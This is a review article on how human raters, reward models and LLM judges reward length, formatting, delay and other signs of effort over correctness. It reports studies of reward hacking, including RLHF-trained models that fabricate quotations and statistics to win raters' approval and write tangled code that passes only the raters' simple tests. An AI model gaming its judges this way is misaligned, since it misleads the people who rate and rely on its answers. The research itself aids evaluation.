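# When judges reward the appearance of effort instead of correct work

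## What a judge can see and what it has to guess

AI developers need to know how good their systems' outputs are, but for many tasks they cannot afford to have an expert check every one. They rely instead on a judge, which may be a person, a language model or a model trained only to give scores. The judge reads an output and scores it, often without being able to check whether it is right. It can see effort signals, such as length, headings, reasoning steps, citations, figures and a log of searches. These suggest that work went into the result, and often it did. Rewarding the signals themselves is a problem because people use judges' scores to compare AI systems, choose among their answers and train them.

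An example of this difficulty comes from LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs that Zeng, Yu and colleagues assembled to test judges (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023). The instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. One answer is just "96", which is correct. The other says to multiply the side by itself twice and concludes that the area for a side s is 6s². It never gives a number, and its rule in words, taken literally, gives the cube's volume.

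Anyone who remembers some geometry can settle this in seconds. A judge without that knowledge can't tell from the short answer whether it is right. The model originally wrote "144", which the researchers corrected by hand, but 144 and 96 look equally good to a judge that cannot do the calculation. The longer answer at least contains a rule, a "therefore" and a formula that such a judge can look at.

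In 2023 a GPT-4 judge with a plain prompt picked the right answer in 93.5% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the pairs built to mislead, and judges based on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading ones. Later models show the same weakness. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 openly downloadable judges on the misleading pairs and found that they agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, against a median of 89% on easy pairs. Neither result shows how often judges fail in ordinary use, because Zeng and colleagues threw out candidate pairs that most of their ChatGPT-based judges got right, and always choosing the shorter answer would score about 80% on the pairs that remained.

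### Kinds of judge and uses of a score

Human raters vote for one of two answers or give marks. Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences; it takes a question and an answer and returns a number, with no reasons. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with a grading prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, with instructions to analyse step by step and then give a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Such a prompt may also contain a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply.

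A judge can compare two answers or score one at a time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes.

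The developer may give the judge a correct answer for comparison. A judge without one is called reference-free. Having a reference can make a large difference, even on problems the judge can solve. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 judgments, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the misjudged problems when they asked it separately. So a judge that fails to check an answer may have been able to check it, but followed the answer it was shown instead.

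Developers also decide how much of an output the judge reads. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early literacy, removed the model's reasoning before judging so that a long trace could not dwarf the answer.

Scores have three main uses: ranking models, selecting answers, and training models. On Chatbot Arena, the public site that Zheng and colleagues describe, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote, and the site ranks the models by those votes. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers to one question and returns the one with the highest score. In training, developers adjust a model, called the policy, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike ranking, selection and training change which answers people get, so they can turn a small flaw in the judge into a large one.

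### A simple model of the score

Write the score as

score = a × correctness + b × effort signals + noise

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and effort signals are a count. The weight a is the number of points the judge gives for a right answer, and b is the number it gives for each effort signal. Noise covers everything that makes a judge mark the same answer differently on different days. A judge that cannot check correctness at all has a = 0. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same form, with true reward plus a bias term plus noise.

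Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Let a = 3 and b = 1, and leave out the noise. A model answers a hard question, and its answers fall into three groups:

- 49% are right and carry three effort signals, so they score 6.
- 49% are wrong and carry one signal, so they score 1.
- 2% are wrong and carry seven signals, so they score 7.

(The proportions come from a worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which makes the same point with a reward of 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × a spurious score.)

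When this judge compares a random right answer with a random wrong one, it prefers the right one 96% of the time, because only the rare showy wrong answer scores higher. The weight on effort therefore does little harm. It even helps once noise is added back, because it widens the gap between ordinary right and wrong answers from 3 points to 5, so noise of a point or two seldom reverses their order.

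Now let someone select for the score, by drawing several answers and keeping the best.

| Answers drawn | Average score of the one kept | Kept answer is right | Kept answer is right if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 86% | 93% |
| 16 | 6.3 | 72% | over 99% |
| 100 | 6.9 | 13% | over 99% |

The same judge scores every row. Its score is a good guide when there are only a handful of draws, because they usually include a right answer and seldom a showy wrong one. A hundred draws almost always include a showy wrong answer, and the judge scores it highest. The average score rises with each row while the share of right answers rises and then collapses, so anyone watching only the score would see steady improvement.

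The collapse depends on those rare wrong answers that carry more than five signals. Without them, the right answers would win however many answers one drew. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) generalises this under Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selection on an imperfect score stays useful while extreme quality is more common than extreme scoring error, but becomes useless and then harmful as large errors grow relatively more common. The size of an error matters less than what it favours. A judge that adds the same constant to every answer's score is miscalibrated but still ranks the answers perfectly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

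Reward hacking is gaining a high score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, which only counts cases where raising the imperfect reward lowers the true objective. The wider sense also includes cases where quality stays the same, such as one that Wahi reports from a production system. Without any retraining of the model, a revised prompt raised the share of rationales that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

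### Three relations between effort and correctness

Effort can make an answer correct. A model that works through a long calculation in steps may avoid a mistake, and a search may turn up a date it could not otherwise have supplied.

In other cases, visible effort accompanies correctness but doesn't cause it. A capable model may get a sum right and also set it out under neat headings, but the sum would be just as correct without them.

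Performed effort means signs of effort that do nothing to make the result more correct, such as a list of sources that the answer never uses or a "verification" paragraph that only restates the conclusion.

Effort that improved an answer can look identical on the page to effort that didn't. Telling them apart requires changing how the model produces the answer, for instance by stopping it from reasoning or searching and seeing whether its accuracy falls. Deleting the reasoning afterwards doesn't test this, because it changes what the judge sees but not whether the final answer is correct.

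Training can also turn effort that accompanies correctness into performed effort. Wang and colleagues built judges with a known b by adding a fixed bonus whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight training runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and it did so sooner when the feature had accompanied success early in training. On a set of health questions, exploitation began at step 68 for a feature that was about as common in successful answers as in failed ones (odds ratio 1.02), but only at step 460 for one that was rarer in successful answers (0.57). The ordering was the same on a second data set. With only three features per data set, the evidence is limited, but it fits a simple account in which training that reinforces good answers also reinforces whatever comes with them.

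A judge can have good reason to prefer longer or better-sourced answers. In the invented population above, a judge with a = 0, which only counts effort signals, also prefers the right answer in 96% of right–wrong pairs, so a judge that cannot check answers should not ignore those signals. Citations give readers somewhere to check the claim. Longer answers also often contain substance that shorter ones lack. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language-model judges pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer, and they chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. When the longer answer was an expansion that deserved no more than a tie, the judges disagreed. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer far more often than the shorter, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter. Preferring the longer answer was therefore sound judgment on the first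 set of pairs but a bias on the second.

### Measuring what a judge responds to

To find out which it is, one needs ground truth, meaning a check of correctness that does not depend on the judge, such as a known answer or a test suite. Human ratings are a weaker standard than people often assume. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces an official data set label that gives a correct "no" a 2 and a longer, incoherent reply a 4. A stronger judge is no substitute for ground truth either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its training judge against a unanimous panel of three frontier models, but describes the panel as a better reference, not as ground truth. Even a test suite covers only the requirements that someone thought to test.

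When ground truth is available, the most informative measure of a judge is usually its false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts as right, which a pass rate doesn't show. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model judge its own answers to school maths problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. Out of every 1,000 answers, 209 were right and 791 wrong. The judge accepted about 201 of the right ones and 515 of the wrong ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 65%, and most of the answers it accepted were wrong, although its pass rate of 72% might suggest a competent model.

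A false-positive rate doesn't show why the judge was fooled, and neither does a correlation between scores and features such as length. In the invented population, ordinary answers with three signals score 6 and those with one score 1, so an analyst who knew only the scores and signal counts would estimate that each signal adds 2.5 points. Each signal actually adds 1 point, and the rest of the gap comes from points for correctness. A judge that gave 2.5 points per signal and nothing for correctness would produce the same gap. Because the correlation can't separate the effect of signals from the effect of correctness, it can predict scores for similar answers but not what happens when a policy adds signals without adding correctness.

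A matched pair is two versions of an output that differ in only one feature, so any change in score must come from that feature. Matched pairs are hard to make from real text, because a language model asked to change one thing tends to change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RATE*. They planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel, then had a model rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. One review went from −7.6 to −5.6 on a reward model's scale, as if the opening vowel had lowered its score by two points. But the rewriter had also fixed the typos. When they had it rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had not affected the score.

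Comparing the two rewrites cancels these stray changes, provided the rewriter makes them equally in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under study. The method found much smaller effects for length than the plain comparison did when applied to several leading reward models of the time.

Correlations are not always so misleading. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fitted a regression to models' ordinary choices between numbers and between first names, and it predicted the results of near-matched pairs well (correlations of 0.94 and 0.88). A number or a name has few features, so an analyst can list most of them, but a list of features for long answers to hard questions is likely to leave out correctness.

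Matched pairs can also hold the appearance fixed and change only whether the answer is right, which measures a. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They gave each such answer a twin with the same citation, but dated the question before the replacement existed, so the answer was correct. Without the twins, a judge that objects to every old citation would look excellent, because it would catch every fault. The twins exposed one such model in the pilot, which flagged almost every old citation whatever the question's date. The four judges in the main study passed nearly all of the twins.

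## Human judges: time spent, long explanations and persuasive answers

Psychologists ran matched pairs on human judges long before anyone ran them on language models. In the simplest design, everyone sees the same object and the researchers change only what they say about the work that went into it. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt used this design in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), which named the habit of treating effort as a sign of quality.

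Researchers asked people to read a poem and say how much they liked it, how good it was and what a poetry magazine would pay for it. They told half the readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and the other half that he had spent 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it. The researchers then showed people two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. They told half the participants that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and told the other half the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had. Self-described art experts relied on the hours about as much as novices did.

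Another experiment, on pictures of medieval arms and armour, comes closest to testing a judge who can't check an answer. Participants were told that the smith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on a piece, and saw it in either a sharp or a low-resolution image. They gave higher ratings when told the piece had taken more hours, and the difference was larger when the image was low-resolution.

Only some of these results have been replicated. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and reproduced only the painting result. A revised poem experiment on Prolific, a similar site, gave mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so the armour experiment seems to rest on the original data alone.

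The results may differ because each person in the painting experiment saw two works and was told two durations, while each reader of the poem was told only one. A reader who doesn't know how long poems usually take may not be able to tell whether eighteen hours is a lot.

The effect also depends on what people believe about good work. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they changed only whether participants judged the work's quality or the artist's talent first. Both times, participants took effort as a sign of quality only when they had the effort idea in mind. Someone thinking about talent could just as well read long hours as a sign that the artist struggled.

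People also overrate their own work when it took more effort. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 participants each wrote an advertising slogan, some under conditions that demanded more effort. The high-effort group rated their own slogans 4.84 on average, compared with 3.95 in the low-effort group. Independent judges rated the two groups' slogans almost the same (2.54 and 2.48 on a seven-point scale).

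*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the research, describes an experiment that varied both the supposed creator of a work and the supposed effort behind it. Participants gave the highest creativity ratings to human work with high effort, followed by human work with low effort, AI work with high effort and AI work with low effort. Supposed effort therefore raised the ratings of AI work, but not to the level of low-effort human work.

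People in all of these experiments made judgments of taste or creativity, where no answer is wrong, so the results can't show whether signs of effort make people accept a false claim.

### Showing the work while someone waits

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Some versions showed the search in progress, for instance by listing the airlines the site was checking. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait but showed its work over one that returned identical results immediately.

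In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) summarize these experiments and point out that showing users the search made them value the service more, whereas changing the number of sites actually searched made no difference. Showing the search helped at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, but users tended to value the service less as the wait grew. A site needs some delay to show anything, but any delay beyond that is a drawback.

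The review of AI art describes a similar finding from a study of robots that draw portraits. People who watched the robots draw rated the portraits more highly than people who only heard that a robot had made them or heard nothing about their origin.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks to do with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They set the wait before the first word of each answer to 2, 9 or 20 seconds, after which the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. People in the 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, although the same model wrote them all. Participants often attributed the delay to deliberation, though long waits made some of them frustrated or doubtful about the system's reliability. Ratings did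 not differ between the 9-second and 20-second groups.

Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) used chatbots that displayed their "thinking", and they also took thinking time as effort. When the chatbot offered emotional support, they felt it was pausing to understand them. When it offered expertise, they described the pause more mechanically, as work towards a better suggestion, and said the pause made them trust the chatbot more.

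Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from an algorithm to be less accurate than fast ones. Participants saw slowness as a sign of effort, but they gave the algorithm no credit for that effort because they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm.

The largest test so far comes from compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, as on Chatbot Arena. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly chose whether to have it write a new answer or to replay one of its stored answers. New answers streamed onto the screen as usual, while stored answers appeared in a fraction of a second. The site's designers had written that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

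Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Among answers to the same question, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote (one that was not a tie) by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). Many stored texts had also appeared as streamed answers, which allowed a comparison with identical wording. Across 265 of these texts, the texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed.

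Voters could also say what was good or bad about an answer, and they more often called the replayed texts incomplete, superficial and incorrect. Arriving sooner can't make a text less correct, so delivery had changed people's judgments of correctness as well as their enjoyment. The experiments on poems and travel sites could not have shown this effect on perceived correctness.

It is less clear that voters were rewarding effort. Text that appears at a readable pace may be easier to follow, and people may skim a block that appears all at once or take it for a stock reply. Chen and colleagues cannot separate these explanations with their data, but some earlier work they cite favours ease of reading. Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed people the same texts at different speeds and found that speed had a small effect on judged quality. Ratings were best at a pace slightly faster than average reading,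 which people also found the most comfortable.

Across 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, visitors did not detectably favor answers that were slower only because the model provider was overloaded. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. Visitors did become less likely to ask a second question, by 1.3 points per doubling. The lack of a detectable gain is compatible with the experiment by Tan and colleagues, which varied only the pause before the first word and found no further benefit after 9 seconds.

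### Long explanations and long essays

An explanation is a more useful sign of effort than a delay, because it can contain reasons to believe the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people use those reasons. Participants saw a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' default explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy. When the researchers varied the explanations, longer ones raised participants' confidence even when the extra length brought no gain in accuracy.

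Participants also responded to the content of the explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can use an honest "I'm not sure", but they also respond to length when it is uninformative.

Essay marking has had this problem for much longer, because examiners have to score huge numbers of essays in a few minutes each. In the 1960s, Ellis Page built an early computer marking program that scored essays using countable features, such as the number of words. Page called these features "proxes" and openly distinguished them from the qualities they stood in for, such as fluency, that a marker cares about.

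Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, spent years testing how much essay scores depend on length. In 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay, marked by people, to the SAT, an American college entrance test. Perelman looked at the marked samples that the College Board had published and told the *New York Times* that someone grading them by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. The figure probably overstates the link across all essays, since an examining body is likely to publish clear examples of each mark. It also doesn't show that length caused the marks, because a good writer may write more in 25 minutes. But the College Board told markers not to penalise factual errors, so they had little reason to check whether a student's claims were true.

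Marking programs learn from human marks, and they can rely on length even more than people do. In *When "the State of the Art" Is Counting Words* (2014), Perelman reanalysed data from a contest between automated marking systems and concluded that the systems gave length far too much weight.

Perelman also tested such programs with nonsensical text. In 2012, the Educational Testing Service's e-rater program gave the top mark of 6 to a 716-word essay padded with nonsensical sentences, and a 5 to a well-argued essay of 567 words. Two years later, Perelman and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which turns a few keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. From the keyword "privacy" it produced an essay with the sentence "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." A commercial marking program gave the essay 5.4 out of 6.

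Good content can't explain the score of a meaningless essay, as it might explain the SAT correlation. However, the result applies to the programs, since a human marker would be very unlikely to miss a page of BABEL. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service published a detector for these essays in 2018, but such a detector can catch the generator's output without changing how much credit an ordinary student gets for padding.

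### Training a model against human raters

Perelman had to work out what would fool the marking programs. A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training without anyone looking for them, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this also happens with weaknesses in people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model built from human ratings. Wen and colleagues trained two small models of the time this way and then asked people to judge the results.

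In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Few people could read the whole passage in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments, and the researchers did not tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

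The researchers trained the reading policy against one of two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human ratings of arguments about similar questions. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

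| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

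True accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. After the model was trained on the Chatbot Arena reward, raters accepted 70% of its wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They were also more often completely confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

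Raters in the programming task spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more errors.

Training taught the reading model to argue better for whatever answer it chose. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. For one wrong answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

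The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program written before training passed 58.3%. Raters easily caught the mistake in the better program because its code was clear. The model had learned to do whatever got past the raters' check, which for code meant passing simple tests, rather than to display effort in general.

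In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute Wen and colleagues' account of all this as the result of ordinary training. In the code, they found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded good but not whether it was true. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question.

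Under those conditions, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so. Accuracy in the original run stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original setup, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

They then repaired the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the gain.

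Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits were part of the design, since human raters also work with limited information. That is true of many raters, but the original paper did not mention these limits, and the reply doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to see the text it was answering questions about. The 2024 reading result is best taken as evidence about an extreme case, in which the policy lacks the information it needs and the judge cannot check its answers. The policy can then learn only to persuade, and the raters' false-positive rates show that this works on people. The result provides little evidence about how often training misleads people when the policy has the information it needs and the reward model can check the answer.

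The programming result has problems too, though less serious ones. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy towards the dense code that raters found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study for either task, so they have shown that the repaired reading model is right more often, but not whether its remaining wrong answers are easier for people to catch.

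## Length and formatting

Length is the easiest sign of effort to measure, followed closely by lists, headings and bold type. Public chatbot comparison sites have collected enough votes to estimate how strongly each of these sways human judges. Researchers can also test automated judges with pairs of answers that differ only in length or formatting.

### Estimating a feature's pull on votes

Counting how often the longer answer wins doesn't isolate the effect of length, because better models may also write more. The usual remedy is a Bradley-Terry model, which predicts the outcome of a contest from the strengths of the two contestants. To measure the pull of length, analysts add a term for it:

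log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × length difference

The odds are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Fitting the model to the votes gives a strength for every chatbot and a single β for length. Because the strengths account for how well each chatbot does overall, β mostly reflects whether a chatbot wins more often than usual when its answer is longer than usual.

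LMSYS, which runs Chatbot Arena, published its version of the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). It divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). It then standardises the result so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all the votes, which means the size of a unit in words depends on the data. If the standard deviation were 0.3, an answer of 650 words would be one unit longer than an answer of 350.

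In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web and found a length coefficient of 0.334. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer that is one unit longer has odds of winning of e^0.334, or about 1.40, which is a 58% chance. Length can also offset a real difference in strength. A chatbot that would win 40% of votes at equal length would win 48% with an answer one unit longer.

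Long answers are of little use for questions that ask for a single fact, such as when the Mona Lisa was painted. On these questions, the coefficient fell to 0.156, which gives odds of 1.17 and a 54% chance of winning. Voters still favoured the longer answer, but less than half as strongly.

LMSYS had found a length coefficient of 0.249 in Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes. The two figures don't show that the pull of length grew, because the users, questions and chatbots differed, and so did the size of a unit. LMSYS also ran the regression with different features included:

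| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When length is left out of the regression, the estimated effect of lists is more than three times as large. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so part of the effect of length is attributed to lists. Leaving out answer quality can inflate the length coefficient in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and better. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational for this reason.

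The adjustment still changed the 2024 rankings a good deal. Once LMSYS accounted for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a similar regression to predict how an automated judge would vote if both answers had the same length.)

Voters in 2025 still favored length and formatting. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application compared pairs of answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties making up the rest. These are raw rates, so longer answers may have won partly because the models that write them are better. When Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini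 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth. That model often answered without Markdown, the markup that chat sites turn into headings, lists and bold type.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they saw the wait as a sign of thought, but compar:IA's visitors showed no preference for slower answers when an overloaded provider caused the delay.

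Judges' preference for formatting may have little to do with effort. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone to the Chatbot Arena regression and found that a positive tone won votes even with formatting left out. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Cheerfulness doesn't indicate effort, so judges may also like lists and headings partly because they are pleasant to read.

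### From a slight preference to a strong one

Reward models learn from human preferences like these, and early ones favored long answers more strongly than people did. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models against reward models on three data sets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies. Training raised the reward in every case but also made the answers longer. To measure how much of the gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band.

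| Data set | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored barely better after training than before, so nearly all the gain in score came from longer answers. This estimate is rough because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. When the researchers kept the policy closer to the original model, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain that didn't come from length rose to only 15%.

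Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, with the highest score at a set target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The last two columns of the table show how often each trained policy beat the model it started from, according to simulated raters built on OpenAI models. Policies trained with the length formula did about as well as those trained with the reward model.

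The simulated raters may have favored length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training for length had evidently changed the answers in other ways too. The researchers suspect that it made them more descriptive, because a penalty for straying from the original model ruled out mere repetition.

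The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56% of WebGPT's labels, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident judgments, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Length is an easy pattern to find in noisy labels, so a reward model can come to rely on it far more than the labelers did.

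In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) later used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make matched pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, they directly compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, so they didn't prefer jargon overall but penalized it much less than people did. They also chose vague answers, which mention many points without developing any, in about 61% of pairs, well above the human rate. The researchers themselves served as the human judges of vagueness, so that comparison is weaker than the others. Three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and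 Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people's choices on length and vagueness.

Formatting gave a different result. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The reward models therefore had little or no formatting bias relative to human preference, but both they and people were biased relative to correctness, since numbering a list of claims doesn't make any of them true. The preference is also much stronger than the small Chatbot Arena coefficient for lists suggests. Most chatbots already use lists, so voters there may mainly be comparing answers that have more lists with answers that have fewer.

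The results for length seem to contradict the public votes, where people favored longer answers. The likely reason is that Bharadwaj and colleagues told a model to make each answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were padding, whereas a longer answer on a public site usually contains more information. The figures for jargon support this explanation. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. When jargon was the main difference between the answers, they chose the one with jargon 20.9% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers probably accompanies expertise, which people seem to have been rewarding.

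Bharadwaj and colleagues also paid most of their raters and required a written reason for each choice, which may have made them read more carefully than casual public voters would. Even so, a positive length coefficient in public votes is weak evidence that people like padding.

### More informative but wrong

Judging is harder when the longer answer adds false information than when it adds only padding. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using judges that take images as well as text. In one example, the question was the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly said that the name wasn't visible. The other gave a name and said it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, even though the same model replied that the photograph didn't show a name when asked the question directly.

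To measure how often this happens, Zou and colleagues had to separate informativeness from correctness. They gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers without the image, and asked which answer was more informative. The prompt told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, and to ignore accuracy. On samples from two benchmarks, GPT-4o's choices matched human annotators' 91% and 94% of the time. The researchers then divided the pairs by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer.

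On the larger benchmark, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. GPT-4o, now the judge and able to see the image, agreed with them in 85.3% of those pairs, but in only 26.3% of the other 32%, where people preferred the less informative answer. Its informativeness bias is the difference between these two agreement rates, 59 points.

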